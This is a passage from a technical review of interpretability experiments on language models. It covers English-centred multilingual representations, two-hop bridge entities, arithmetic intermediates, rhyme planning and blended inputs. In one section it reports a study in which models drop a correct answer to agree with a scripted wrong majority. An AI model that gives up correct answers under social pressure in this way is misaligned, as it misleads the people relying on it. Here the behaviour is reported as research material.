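and the concept survives. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average should be a blend that the model can't use. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and patched the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt at the word to be translated. The model still produced the right Chinese word, with a higher probability than after a patch from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise.

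This is strong evidence that the model uses the same representation for every input language, but that representation could be English rather than language-neutral. If the model converted all five words into the English "book", their average would also be "book", and the patch would work equally well. The experiment also used only simple words that are easy to picture, and concepts that have a word in one language but not in others might behave differently.

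### Which language steers best

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English in the middle layers in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared there. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages.

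Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while grammatical words rarely did in Llama and Aya. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not decode to English. This also counts against a uniform bias toward English tokens, which should affect grammatical words too. Some of the matches are ambiguous because the word is spelled the same in both languages, as "water" is in English and Dutch. To interpret the percentages, we would also need to know how often a word's equivalent in a third language appears. If a French noun often decoded to its Spanish equivalent as well, that would be better evidence of a shared concept than of a step through English.

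Schut and colleagues also used steering vectors, which don't involve the unembedding. To make a model write about a topic, they subtracted its hidden states for contrasting sentences from those for sentences about the topic, then added a multiple of the difference to its hidden states as it wrote. They computed a separate topic vector for each language and used another vector to set the output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. The English topic vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in.

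The lengths of the unembedding rows can't explain this result, because the steering vectors come from hidden states alone. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models select topic words in an English-centred space. But models also process English better, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all languages share. The vectors for one concept were fairly similar across languages, as we would expect if each combined a shared concept with a language-specific part. One could test whether English only gives a cleaner estimate by computing the other languages' vectors from more sentences and checking whether English's advantage shrinks.

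A further experiment blended the hidden states of the same question about a capital city in two languages. The answers were about as accurate as in the two original languages, but the models tended to answer in English. So the choice of output language is also biased toward English, even when the content is shared.

### Latin letters without English words

Some readouts are in the Latin alphabet but not in English. *The Latin Substrate* describes Llama-2-13B converting the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Before the Devanagari letters appeared, the middle-to-upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the sound of the Malayalam word in Latin letters. Such spellings also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B when the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek. So the middle layers don't simply turn everything into English. The readouts seem to follow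 what the task needs, which here is the word's sound rather than its meaning, and to show it in the letters most common in the training data.

The same work found five attention heads in the later part of Llama-3.1-8B that were enough to switch its output from Latin letters to Devanagari. Copying these heads' outputs from a Devanagari run into a Latin-script run switched the script in 36% of cases when only the first token was patched, and in all cases when every token was patched. No small group of heads had a comparable effect in the other direction. Latin script therefore looks like a default that the model produces unless particular late heads add something else. This resembles the example with "big" and 大, in which the state decodes as English until a later layer adds Chinese. But nobody removed the Latin spellings from the hidden states to test whether the model needs them, so they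 could be an intermediate step or an artifact of the lens.

### Replacing "big" with "long"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most direct test of whether a decoded English word affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). The middle layers decoded to "big", "bigger" and "Chinese", as well as to the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the J-lens directions of "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense and separately represents the language it should write in.

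The edit changed the answer to the specific Chinese word that was expected, so the decoded words must reflect information that the model uses. But this is only one prompt, and the result doesn't show that the information is English.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worries that the multilingual results could be spurious for two reasons. The tokens for a word in English and in another language probably have similar directions and differ mainly by a vector for the language. English tokens may also have longer rows, which would make their scores vary more and put them at the top of a readout more often. On balance, Nanda still thinks the model represents things in English by default.

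The swap can't rule out the first of these explanations. It moves the hidden state only along the difference between the two words' directions, so anything that "big" and "long" have in common cancels out, including the fact that both are English. Suppose that a state has coordinates for size, length and language, again with negative values for Chinese, and that each word's direction combines one concept with one language:

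| Word | Direction | Score before the swap, state (3, 0, −1) | Score after the swap, state (0, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| "long" | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| 大 | (1, 0, −1) | 4 | 1 |
| 长 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | 4 |

The swap subtracts three units of "big", adds three units of "long", and leaves the language coordinate at −1. The answer changes from 大 to 长 even though the state leaned toward Chinese throughout. "Big" still came second in the original readout because it shares a concept with 大. Swapping the Chinese directions would make the same edit in this example.

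A control for the real model would be to swap the English and Chinese directions separately. If swapping the English pair changed the answer in layers where swapping the Chinese pair did not, the English word would seem to have a role of its own, provided that the lens estimates both pairs equally well. Gurnee and colleagues compared the depths at which swaps of intermediate words and of answers take effect, but for two-hop questions, not for this prompt. The readout "Chinese" doesn't settle the question either, because a model can represent a language's name without using it to choose the language it writes in, as with "Spanish" in their passage experiment.

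### Models trained on other languages

If the middle layers decode to English because of the training data, they should decode to other languages in models with different data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) used the logit lens to compare models trained mostly on English, English-dominated models trained further on a second language, and models trained from scratch mainly on other languages. According to the summary in *The Latin Substrate*, the middle layers of the Japanese models decoded to either English or Japanese, depending on the target language. Multilingual processing therefore does not require an English stage.

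There is less evidence for Chinese. Dumas and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen 1.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and again found that averaging a concept over languages improved translation. This is evidence that Qwen has a shared representation, but it doesn't show which language that representation would decode to. None of these experiments decoded the middle layers of a model trained mainly on Chinese. Nanda suspects that Chinese models represent things in a mix of Chinese and English.

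If the middle layers of such a model decoded to Chinese while it wrote French, the model might be working in Chinese, or a neutral concept might lie closest to Chinese tokens because they were the most common in training. A better test would use meanings that have separate words in one language but share a word in another. Chinese has different words for an older brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), while English usually uses "brother" for both. If a mostly English model translated between Chinese and another language that makes this distinction, researchers could check whether the layers that decode to "brother" also represent relative age, and whether changing that information there changes the translation. If it did, those layers would be using a concept that the English word alone doesn't express.

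## Two-hop questions and mental arithmetic

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would probably think of a spider and then recall how many legs it has. The spider is the bridge entity, the unstated middle term that connects the two steps, or hops. A language model may not need the bridge entity, because it could have learned to go straight from the question's words to the answer. Texts that mention webs and legs together probably often mention eight as well. The model's middle layers might still decode to "spider" because webs are associated with spiders.

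The swap of "spider" for "ant", which changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to "6", favours the two-hop route, but only for one prompt.

### Early searches for the bridge

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They ran three sizes of Llama-2 on TwoHopFact, a dataset they built with 45,595 prompts of 52 types. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

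For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of descriptions such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of the bridge's name, in this case Stevie Wonder. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed the relation from "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the model didn't identify the bridge, the original prompt should give that token the higher probability only half the time. At the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the original prompt gave it the higher probability in 71% of cases when the song changed and 63% when the relation changed. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 78% and 76%.

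For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the bridge's probability, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it moved closer for 61% to 65% of prompts. Chance was again 50%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Both tests succeeded together for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds almost no evidence that the second hop builds on the first. Results also varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests more than 64% of the time, which is the rate expected if each test succeeded independently 80% of the time.

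The low rates for the second hop may be partly due to the choice of lens, because the nudge used logit-lens directions. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped American states in Gemma-3-4B, the swaps succeeded 92% of the time with J-lens directions and 38% of the time with logit-lens directions.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude memorised answers before looking for the bridge. They started with 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and dropped any that the model could answer from a fragment. If the model said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", it might not need the bridge, John Lennon, to answer the full question.

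They decoded hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model describe what the state represents. On questions that the six models answered correctly, Patchscopes recovered the bridge from the end of the phrase describing it in the question in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In every model, the bridge became decodable at that position at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer did at the last token of the question. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the averages were layer 8 for the bridge and layer 17 for the answer.

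This order fits a two-hop computation, but the model might work out "John Lennon" during the decoding, because Patchscopes runs the inserted state through further layers before the model writes anything. Biran and colleagues also tried inserting the state at many layers of the second prompt and sampled three descriptions each time, which gave the right name many chances to appear.

They then looked at questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. They attribute these errors to the first hop sometimes finishing too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, which let the model process it again. This back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

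A question counts as repaired in those rates if any pair of layers worked. With 40 layers there are 780 possible pairs, and Biran and colleagues don't report how often the same search would produce a particular wrong answer. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

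Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, also studied failures on two-hop questions. They used the logit lens to track the unstated intermediate result and concluded that a model succeeds only if it both produces this result and uses it. By intervening on the model, they traced both functions to a small number of attention modules, and they could repair failures by editing those modules' parameters. They acknowledge that the logit lens only approximates what a hidden state contains.

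By 2025, researchers could replace the bridge and predict the new answer. According to Zahedi and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku goes through an internal "Texas" step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced Texas with California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

### How often the swap works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this kind of test to 50 two-hop prompts. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues randomly picked a replacement from the same category as the true bridge and swapped the two J-lens directions at every token position. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

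A successful swap shows that the model can compute an answer from an inserted bridge, but not that it needs one. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, Sonnet's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. This is only indirect evidence that the model needs the bridge, because the ablation removes other concepts too. The ablation also lowered performance on translation, summaries and ordinary trivia questions.

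A J-lens direction is only one estimate of how a model represents a concept. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built another estimate without the lens. For a bridge such as China, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all bridges. They split the resulting vector into a part that they could build from 25 J-lens directions, which held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped bridges using each part alone:

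| What they swapped | New bridge's answer came first |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens directions | 60% |
| The part built from J-lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part clamped | 6% |

The small part that decodes to words therefore influenced the answer far more than the remainder did. Even the remainder's 28% may depend on that part, because later layers could read the new bridge from the remainder and write it back along the J-lens directions. Clamping prevents this by holding the J-lens part at its values from the unedited run. But the clamp also keeps the original bridge in place, so the drop to 6% may be partly because that bridge still supports the old answer.

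### Following a sum through the layers

An arithmetic problem can have several intermediate results in a known order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7. At the last token, the J-lens ranks of all three numbers improved together after the first third of the model. They then separated in the order of the calculation:

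| Number | First reaches the top of the readout | Changing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | About 71% of depth | About 71% of depth |
| 42 | About 79% | About 79% |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

The last column comes from patching without the J-lens. To replace 21 with 30, for example, one averages the hidden states from many problems where the first sum is 30, subtracts the average from problems where it is 21, and adds the difference to the hidden state at one layer. If the model then doubles the new number and adds 7, its answer should be 67. Gurnee and colleagues tried several replacement values at each layer and measured whether the answer implied by the replacement overtook the original answer, 49.

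Patching the first sum worked at around 71% of the model's depth but had no effect much earlier or later. Later patches presumably failed because the model had already used the number. The agreement between the two columns is strong evidence that the J-lens showed these numbers when the model was using them. The steps may overlap more than the table suggests, because the measurements covered only 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points of depth apart.

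Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens swaps on Sonnet 4.5 to test what the model does with each intermediate result. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which result it replaced, as we would expect if the model doubles the first result and then adds 7 to the second.

The readouts also contained the word "doubled". Swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). The model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it, so its steps don't necessarily match how the problem is written.

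### Could the swap work without a second hop?

The model might reach the answer through a direction that the bridge and the answer share. If asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might get "French" from "champagne" and "capital" from the question, and the sum of the two could be close to "Paris". It would not need to identify France and then look up its capital.

To see why a swap would still work, suppose that a hidden state has coordinates for French, Japanese, country and capital, in that order:

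| Word | Direction | Score before the swap, state (3, 0, 0, 3) | Score after the swap, state (0, 3, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Tokyo | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 | 6 |

Swapping France for Japan replaces "French" with "Japanese" and leaves "capital" unchanged, so the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo". Swapping Paris for Tokyo would make the same edit. If the model worked this way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

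The bridge's direction may also already contain some of the answer. If the spider direction includes a small component of the "8" direction, and the ant direction a small component of the "6" direction, swapping the animal directions would also swap the numbers. This explanation also predicts that bridge swaps and answer swaps take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the bridge swap and the answer swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, and the bridge swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model was therefore using the bridge at a stage when changing the answer's direction did not yet have the same effect. Because the figure is a median over successful swaps, a shared direction could still explain a few of the prompts. It can't easily explain the arithmetic results, in which inserting 63 gave two different answers.

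The memorised shortcut is harder to exclude. If a model relied entirely on one, swapping the bridge should not change the answer, and the answer should become readable no later than the bridge. The model might also answer correctly when part of the question is missing. Biran and colleagues removed the questions where this happened (10% to 14%, depending on the model), but their filter can't detect answers the model memorised for the whole question.

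The evidence from Gemma-3-4B is mixed. Zahedi and colleagues tested the model on 46 questions asking for the capital of an American city's state and 51 asking for the capital of the country of a city elsewhere. Gemma answered 55 of the 97 correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, as we would expect if it had completed the first hop but not the second.

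At the last token, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of correct answers about American cities. For cities elsewhere, in 77% of cases the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or an earlier one, which looks like a memorised link from city to capital. But when Zahedi and colleagues swapped the country at the city's token, Gemma gave the new country's capital in 98% of trials.

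These two results are compatible if Gemma has both routes. The swap inserted the new country at four times the strength of the old one, which may have activated a route from country to capital that the model doesn't normally depend on. Removing the country without inserting another would be a better test. If the model still gave the right capital, it would have another way to reach the answer. This objection applies less to the swaps in the Claude models, which exchanged the strengths of the two words without increasing them.

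### A matched control entity

Finding a bridge in a long readout is weak evidence without a matched baseline. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared each bridge with a control from the same category. In their example, the question is what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The bridge is Spain, and the control is a randomly chosen bridge from another question that the same model can answer. The control appears nowhere in the conversation.

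Their score is the share of readouts with the bridge in the top 100 tokens, minus the share with the control there. If the bridge is in the top 100 in 90% of readouts and the control in 5%, the score is 0.85. A lens that just lists countries would score about zero. Because the control comes from a question that the same model can answer, the comparison also accounts for how prominent such names are in that model.

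Ni and Zou used this score to study models that give in to a majority. A model first answered a two-hop question correctly. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model had to answer again. When it switched to the wrong answer, the J-lens score for its original bridge was 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. When only the top ten tokens counted, instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and zero in the other three. Most of these bridges therefore ranked well above chance but too low to appear in a short word list.

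The control also helps interpret interventions. Ni and Zou pushed the hidden states of models that had given in toward the original bridge. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed toward the control. In Gemma, pushing toward the original bridge did no better than pushing toward the control, and in Llama it had no effect.

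A random control doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. Portugal is more closely associated with the Sagrada Familia than Japan is, so a score measured against Japan may partly reflect loose association. Controls as closely related to the question as the bridge would make the test stricter.

Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step and checked whether the correct answer ranked first anywhere in the readouts from the question, before the model had written any reasoning. As a control, they ran the same check on a wrong answer of the same kind. On two-hop questions about the country where a celebrity was born, the correct answer ranked first in 39% of cases with the logit lens and 43% with the J-lens, while the wrong answer ranked first in at most 5%. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the correct answer ranked first in 5% to 7% of cases, but a wrong object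 from the same puzzle ranked first in 16% to 20%, so these readouts are not good evidence that the model sometimes found the answer early.

### Why some swaps fail

Bridge swaps failed for 30% of prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and for 46% in Haiku 4.5. The models may have memorised the answers to some of these questions. But another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that swaps also fail when the model must be using the information.

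One experiment used prompts that named a country, month, animal or number word and asked for one of four facts about it, such as a country's capital, main language or continent. The same edit swapped the named item for another from its category, whichever fact the prompt asked for. The model then gave the new item's answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps sometimes worked for months and rarely for animals. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101.

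The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the hidden state pointed along the original item's J-lens direction before the edit. If the state hardly contains that direction, there is little to swap. In most failures the model kept its original answer, although the new answer often moved up the ranking. This suggests that many edits failed because they were too weak, not because the model didn't use the item.

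The model may calculate with small numbers in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture. Sonnet 4.5's results on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 give some support for this. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer, although the model needed both to calculate 21. Swapping 7 raised the probability of the answer implied by the new number but didn't make it the most likely one. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model took a shortcut.

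Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the readable words in this calculation influenced one another. Most of the influence on the output came from parts of the hidden states that the J-lens doesn't decode into words, so "21", "doubled" and "42" are only some of the real steps in the calculation.

A swap can also fail because it is made too late. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state at "Dallas" with the one from the same question about Oakland. This changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25, because the relevant information had already been copied to the last token. A swap after that point would fail even if the model had used Texas a few layers earlier. Bridge entities whose names span several tokens are a separate problem, because the J-lens has no single direction for them.

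### Steps toward an answer are not rivals to it

The swaps and the arithmetic experiments are strong evidence that the model computes intermediate steps, but not that it compares rival answers. In the sum, Opus 4.5 added 4 and 17 to get 21, then used 21 to calculate 42 (21 × 2). A heatmap showing 21, then 42, then 49 could be misread as the model changing its answer twice.

In the swap experiment, the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", so the model's ability to continue from "ant" doesn't show that it had considered ants as an alternative before the edit.

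Some readouts do contain wrong words of the right kind. In the Dallas question, the J-lens's top word at the last token was "Illinois" at layers 17, 21 and 23, "Washington" at layer 24 and "Texas" at layer 25. These words aren't clear evidence of a search through the states, because "Illinois" was also the top word at several layers at the token "state", which comes before "Dallas" in the prompt. Hidden states there can't contain information about Dallas, so at that token "Illinois" can't be a guess about where the city is. The simplest explanation is that the prompt has mentioned a state and "Illinois" is a common continuation, which could also explain why it appears at the last token.

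In the sum, the words Gurnee and colleagues grouped with 21 included 26 and 29. These could be rival results, or they could come from a single rough estimate that later layers refine. Gurnee and colleagues note that their method of splitting a hidden state into words can pick up a concept closely related to one that is still forming. They didn't test whether the model represents 26 separately from 21.

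The study of majority pressure comes closer to finding rival answers. In models that had given in to the majority, Ni and Zou found that both the original bridge and the one behind the majority's answer scored above the control on average. Spain and Italy, for example, would be rival answers to which country is meant. But they didn't test whether both bridges were present in the same hidden state. The averages would look the same if some runs contained only the original bridge and others only the majority's.

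Most two-hop questions are also poor tests of deliberation because researchers choose them to have one clear intermediate answer. Nothing in "the animal that spins webs" suggests an ant, so even a model that can weigh alternatives would have no reason to do so here.

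## Several candidates at once: rhymes, ambiguous words and runners-up

A rhyming couplet gives a model a choice of words, unlike a question about the animal that spins webs. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the next line could end in "rabbit" or "habit", and the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call it improvisation if the model writes the line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end, and planning if it chooses an ending first and writes toward it. Planning alone isn't deliberation, because a model can plan for one word without representing any other.

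### Two rhymes before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues studied this couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ended the second line with "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs and breaks their computation into features, each ideally tied to one concept. At the line break before the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

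They then suppressed both features and injected one for "green", one token position at a time. The edit changed the line's ending only when it was made at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

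"Rabbit" and "habit" are possible answers to the same question and are active at the same position, so they are more like competing candidates than anything in the two-hop experiments. But both words rhyme with "grab it", and a representation of that sound alone might activate both features. The experiment with "green" suppressed both features together, so it can't show that each had its own effect. Even if the model writes "habit" when only "rabbit" is suppressed, "habit" may have started to affect the output only after the suppression. Suppressing only "habit" would be more informative, because if the two had been competing, the model should then favour "rabbit" more strongly.

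In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and at the start of the second line the J-lens decoded to "fight". The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped the direction of "fight" for that of "light", "coming fight" became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending must have influenced the words leading up to it.

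This is good evidence of planning, though from a single poem. The researchers made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show where the model held the plan. They also supplied "light" themselves and don't report whether the model had represented it as an alternative.

### The same test on small open models

Jacopin tested how far the Haiku result generalises, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. Jacopin combined these models with open transcoders and rhymes in seven different setups. Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing a finished line back through the model. No tool for doing this existed for the open transcoders, so Jacopin looked for features that directly raise the score of a rhyme word.

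The first prompts were poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. As in the Haiku model, the edit had an effect at only one position. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six of the seven setups and the token before it in the other, never a line break. The injected word reached a probability of 85% in Llama and 48% in one Gemma setup, but stayed below 1% in the remaining five.

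Random controls show that when an edit works at only one position, this is weak evidence of a decision there. In three setups, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features and ten random directions. Most of the random features also had their largest effect at the last token, where they raised the score of whichever word they promoted, though never to more than 0.3%. Any edit near the output has a short path to the next word. The rhyme features differed only in the size of their effect. In a Gemma model with randomised weights, the same edit had almost no effect.

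Jacopin then let the models write the whole last line and made the edit at the line break before it. In one Gemma setup, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, but few lines ended in a rhyme with it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the poem's original rhyme. The edit raised the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme from 21 to 38, but some of those endings merely repeated or rhymed with the "around" already in the line. When lines with "around" before the ending are excluded, the number fell from 20 to 4 after the edit.

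These edits could have missed a plan that the chosen features don't capture, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which needs no features. The test used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Copying Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at the line break from the first poem into the second, at every layer, produced the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines. Without the patch, 4 lines had that rhyme, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

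In this model, the line break hardly influences the rhyme. But the model could still plan the rhyme elsewhere, because later positions can attend directly to the last word of the third line, which the patch didn't change. Patching that word too wouldn't show whether the model plans, since a model that improvises its rhymes also depends on that word.

Jacopin concludes that the study reproduced the shape of the Haiku result but not its mechanism, and thinks this limits the result's scope rather than refuting it. The open models are far smaller than Haiku, and Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who report that planning grows stronger with model size in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The evidence that two rhymes were active together still comes from a model and a transcoder that researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect.

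### A blend of two countries

Researchers can also create rivals directly by making the input ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names. If e_A and e_B are the starting vectors of the two names, the blend is

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the hidden state at the blended token after every layer. Let h(α) be that state at one layer. They measured how far it had moved from the state for country B toward the state for country A:

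share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Suppose the state is (1, 1) for B, (5, 1) for A and (2, 3) for a blend. The blend differs from B by (1, 2), and A differs from B by (4, 0), so the share is 4/16, or 0.25. The second coordinate doesn't affect the share, although it separates the blend from both countries. A state with a share near 0 is therefore closer to B than to A, but may still differ from the normal state for B.

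In the early layers the share was roughly equal to α, so the hidden state followed the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth on, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. To measure how sharp the jump was, Gurnee and colleagues computed how much α had to change for the share to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The required change fell steeply between 21% and 42% of the depth.

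An average share of 0.5 could mean that every state was halfway between the two countries, or that half the states were at one country and half at the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the part of the state along J-lens directions was near one country or the other in most trials, and the rest of the state did the same in later layers. The same blend could end up near different countries in different sentences.

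### A choice or a threshold

A network can switch sharply between two answers without representing them separately. Suppose the hidden state is a single number x, which is 0 for Japan and 1 for France, and each layer replaces x with

3x² − 2x³

If x starts at 0.4, six layers turn it into 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and finally 0.002. If it starts at 0.6, it ends at 0.998. As in the experiment, the early values follow the mixture and the late ones are close to 0 or 1. Yet the state contains only one number, which the layers push away from 0.5, rather than separate amounts of support for France and Japan.

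Sharp boundaries also seem to be common in language models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions of hidden states where small changes hardly affect the output, and borders between them where small changes affect it strongly. The regions became more distinct with training and model size, and seemed to correspond to differences in meaning. A blend of France and Japan may simply fall on one side of such a border. Gurnee and colleagues note the similarity, but also compare the switch to how a stimulus is thought to enter a global workspace in the brain.

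Alternatively, the model might represent support for both countries, with the stronger one suppressing the weaker. The experiment can't distinguish this from a threshold, because raising France's share always lowers Japan's by the same amount. Comparing a blend of 40% France and 60% Japan with one of 40% France, 30% Japan and 30% Brazil could separate the two explanations. If France won only in the second blend, the outcome would depend on the strength of its rivals and not just on a fixed threshold for France.

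The J-lens readouts give no clear sign of a contest either. In some layers before the switch, the J-lens showed country names for unblended inputs but not for ambiguous ones. Gurnee and colleagues recorded only the rank of the higher-placed country, so the results don't show whether the other was present too. They also don't report whether the model then wrote about the country that won. Both countries are present in the earliest layers, but only because the researchers blended them in the input.

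Ambiguous words would avoid that problem. "Bank" has the same starting vector whether it means a riverside or a business, so the model must get the meaning from context. Experimenters could vary the number of clues to each meaning that come before the word, and check whether both meanings are active before one prevails. The experiment with blended countries didn't supply such clues. It used the same 40 sentences for all 16 pairs. The outcome varied between sentences, but we don't know whether anything in them favoured the winning country.

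### Does second place mean considered?

Every readout has a runner-up, even when the hidden state contains only one candidate. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that models determine the top token first, then the runner-up in a separate step, and so on down the ranking. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, using 60,000 tokens from 100 news texts. For each place in the ranking, they found the layer after which the token in that place no longer changed. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. On average, the top five places settled in order of rank.

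The order is only a tendency. For each prediction, they compared the places in pairs and computed

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in which the higher place settled earlier, and D is the number in which it settled later or at the same layer. The average τ was 0.187, so about 59% of the pairs were in order. In a GPT2-XL with random weights, τ was 0.082, or about 54% in order, which is still above chance. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as evidence that the order is built into the transformer architecture. But the random-weights result also weakens the idea that the order reflects decisions about words, because an untrained model has not learned which words could come next.

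Ranking alone may produce much of the order in which the places settle. If the scores of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, the average gap between first and second place is about twice the gap between second and third, and four times the gap between fourth and fifth. Suppose the top five scores are 10, 8, 7, 6.3 and 5.8, and a late layer adds 0.6 to one of them. Adding it to the fifth token moves it into fourth place, but adding it to the second leaves the ranking unchanged. Small late updates would therefore keep reordering the lower places after first place had settled.

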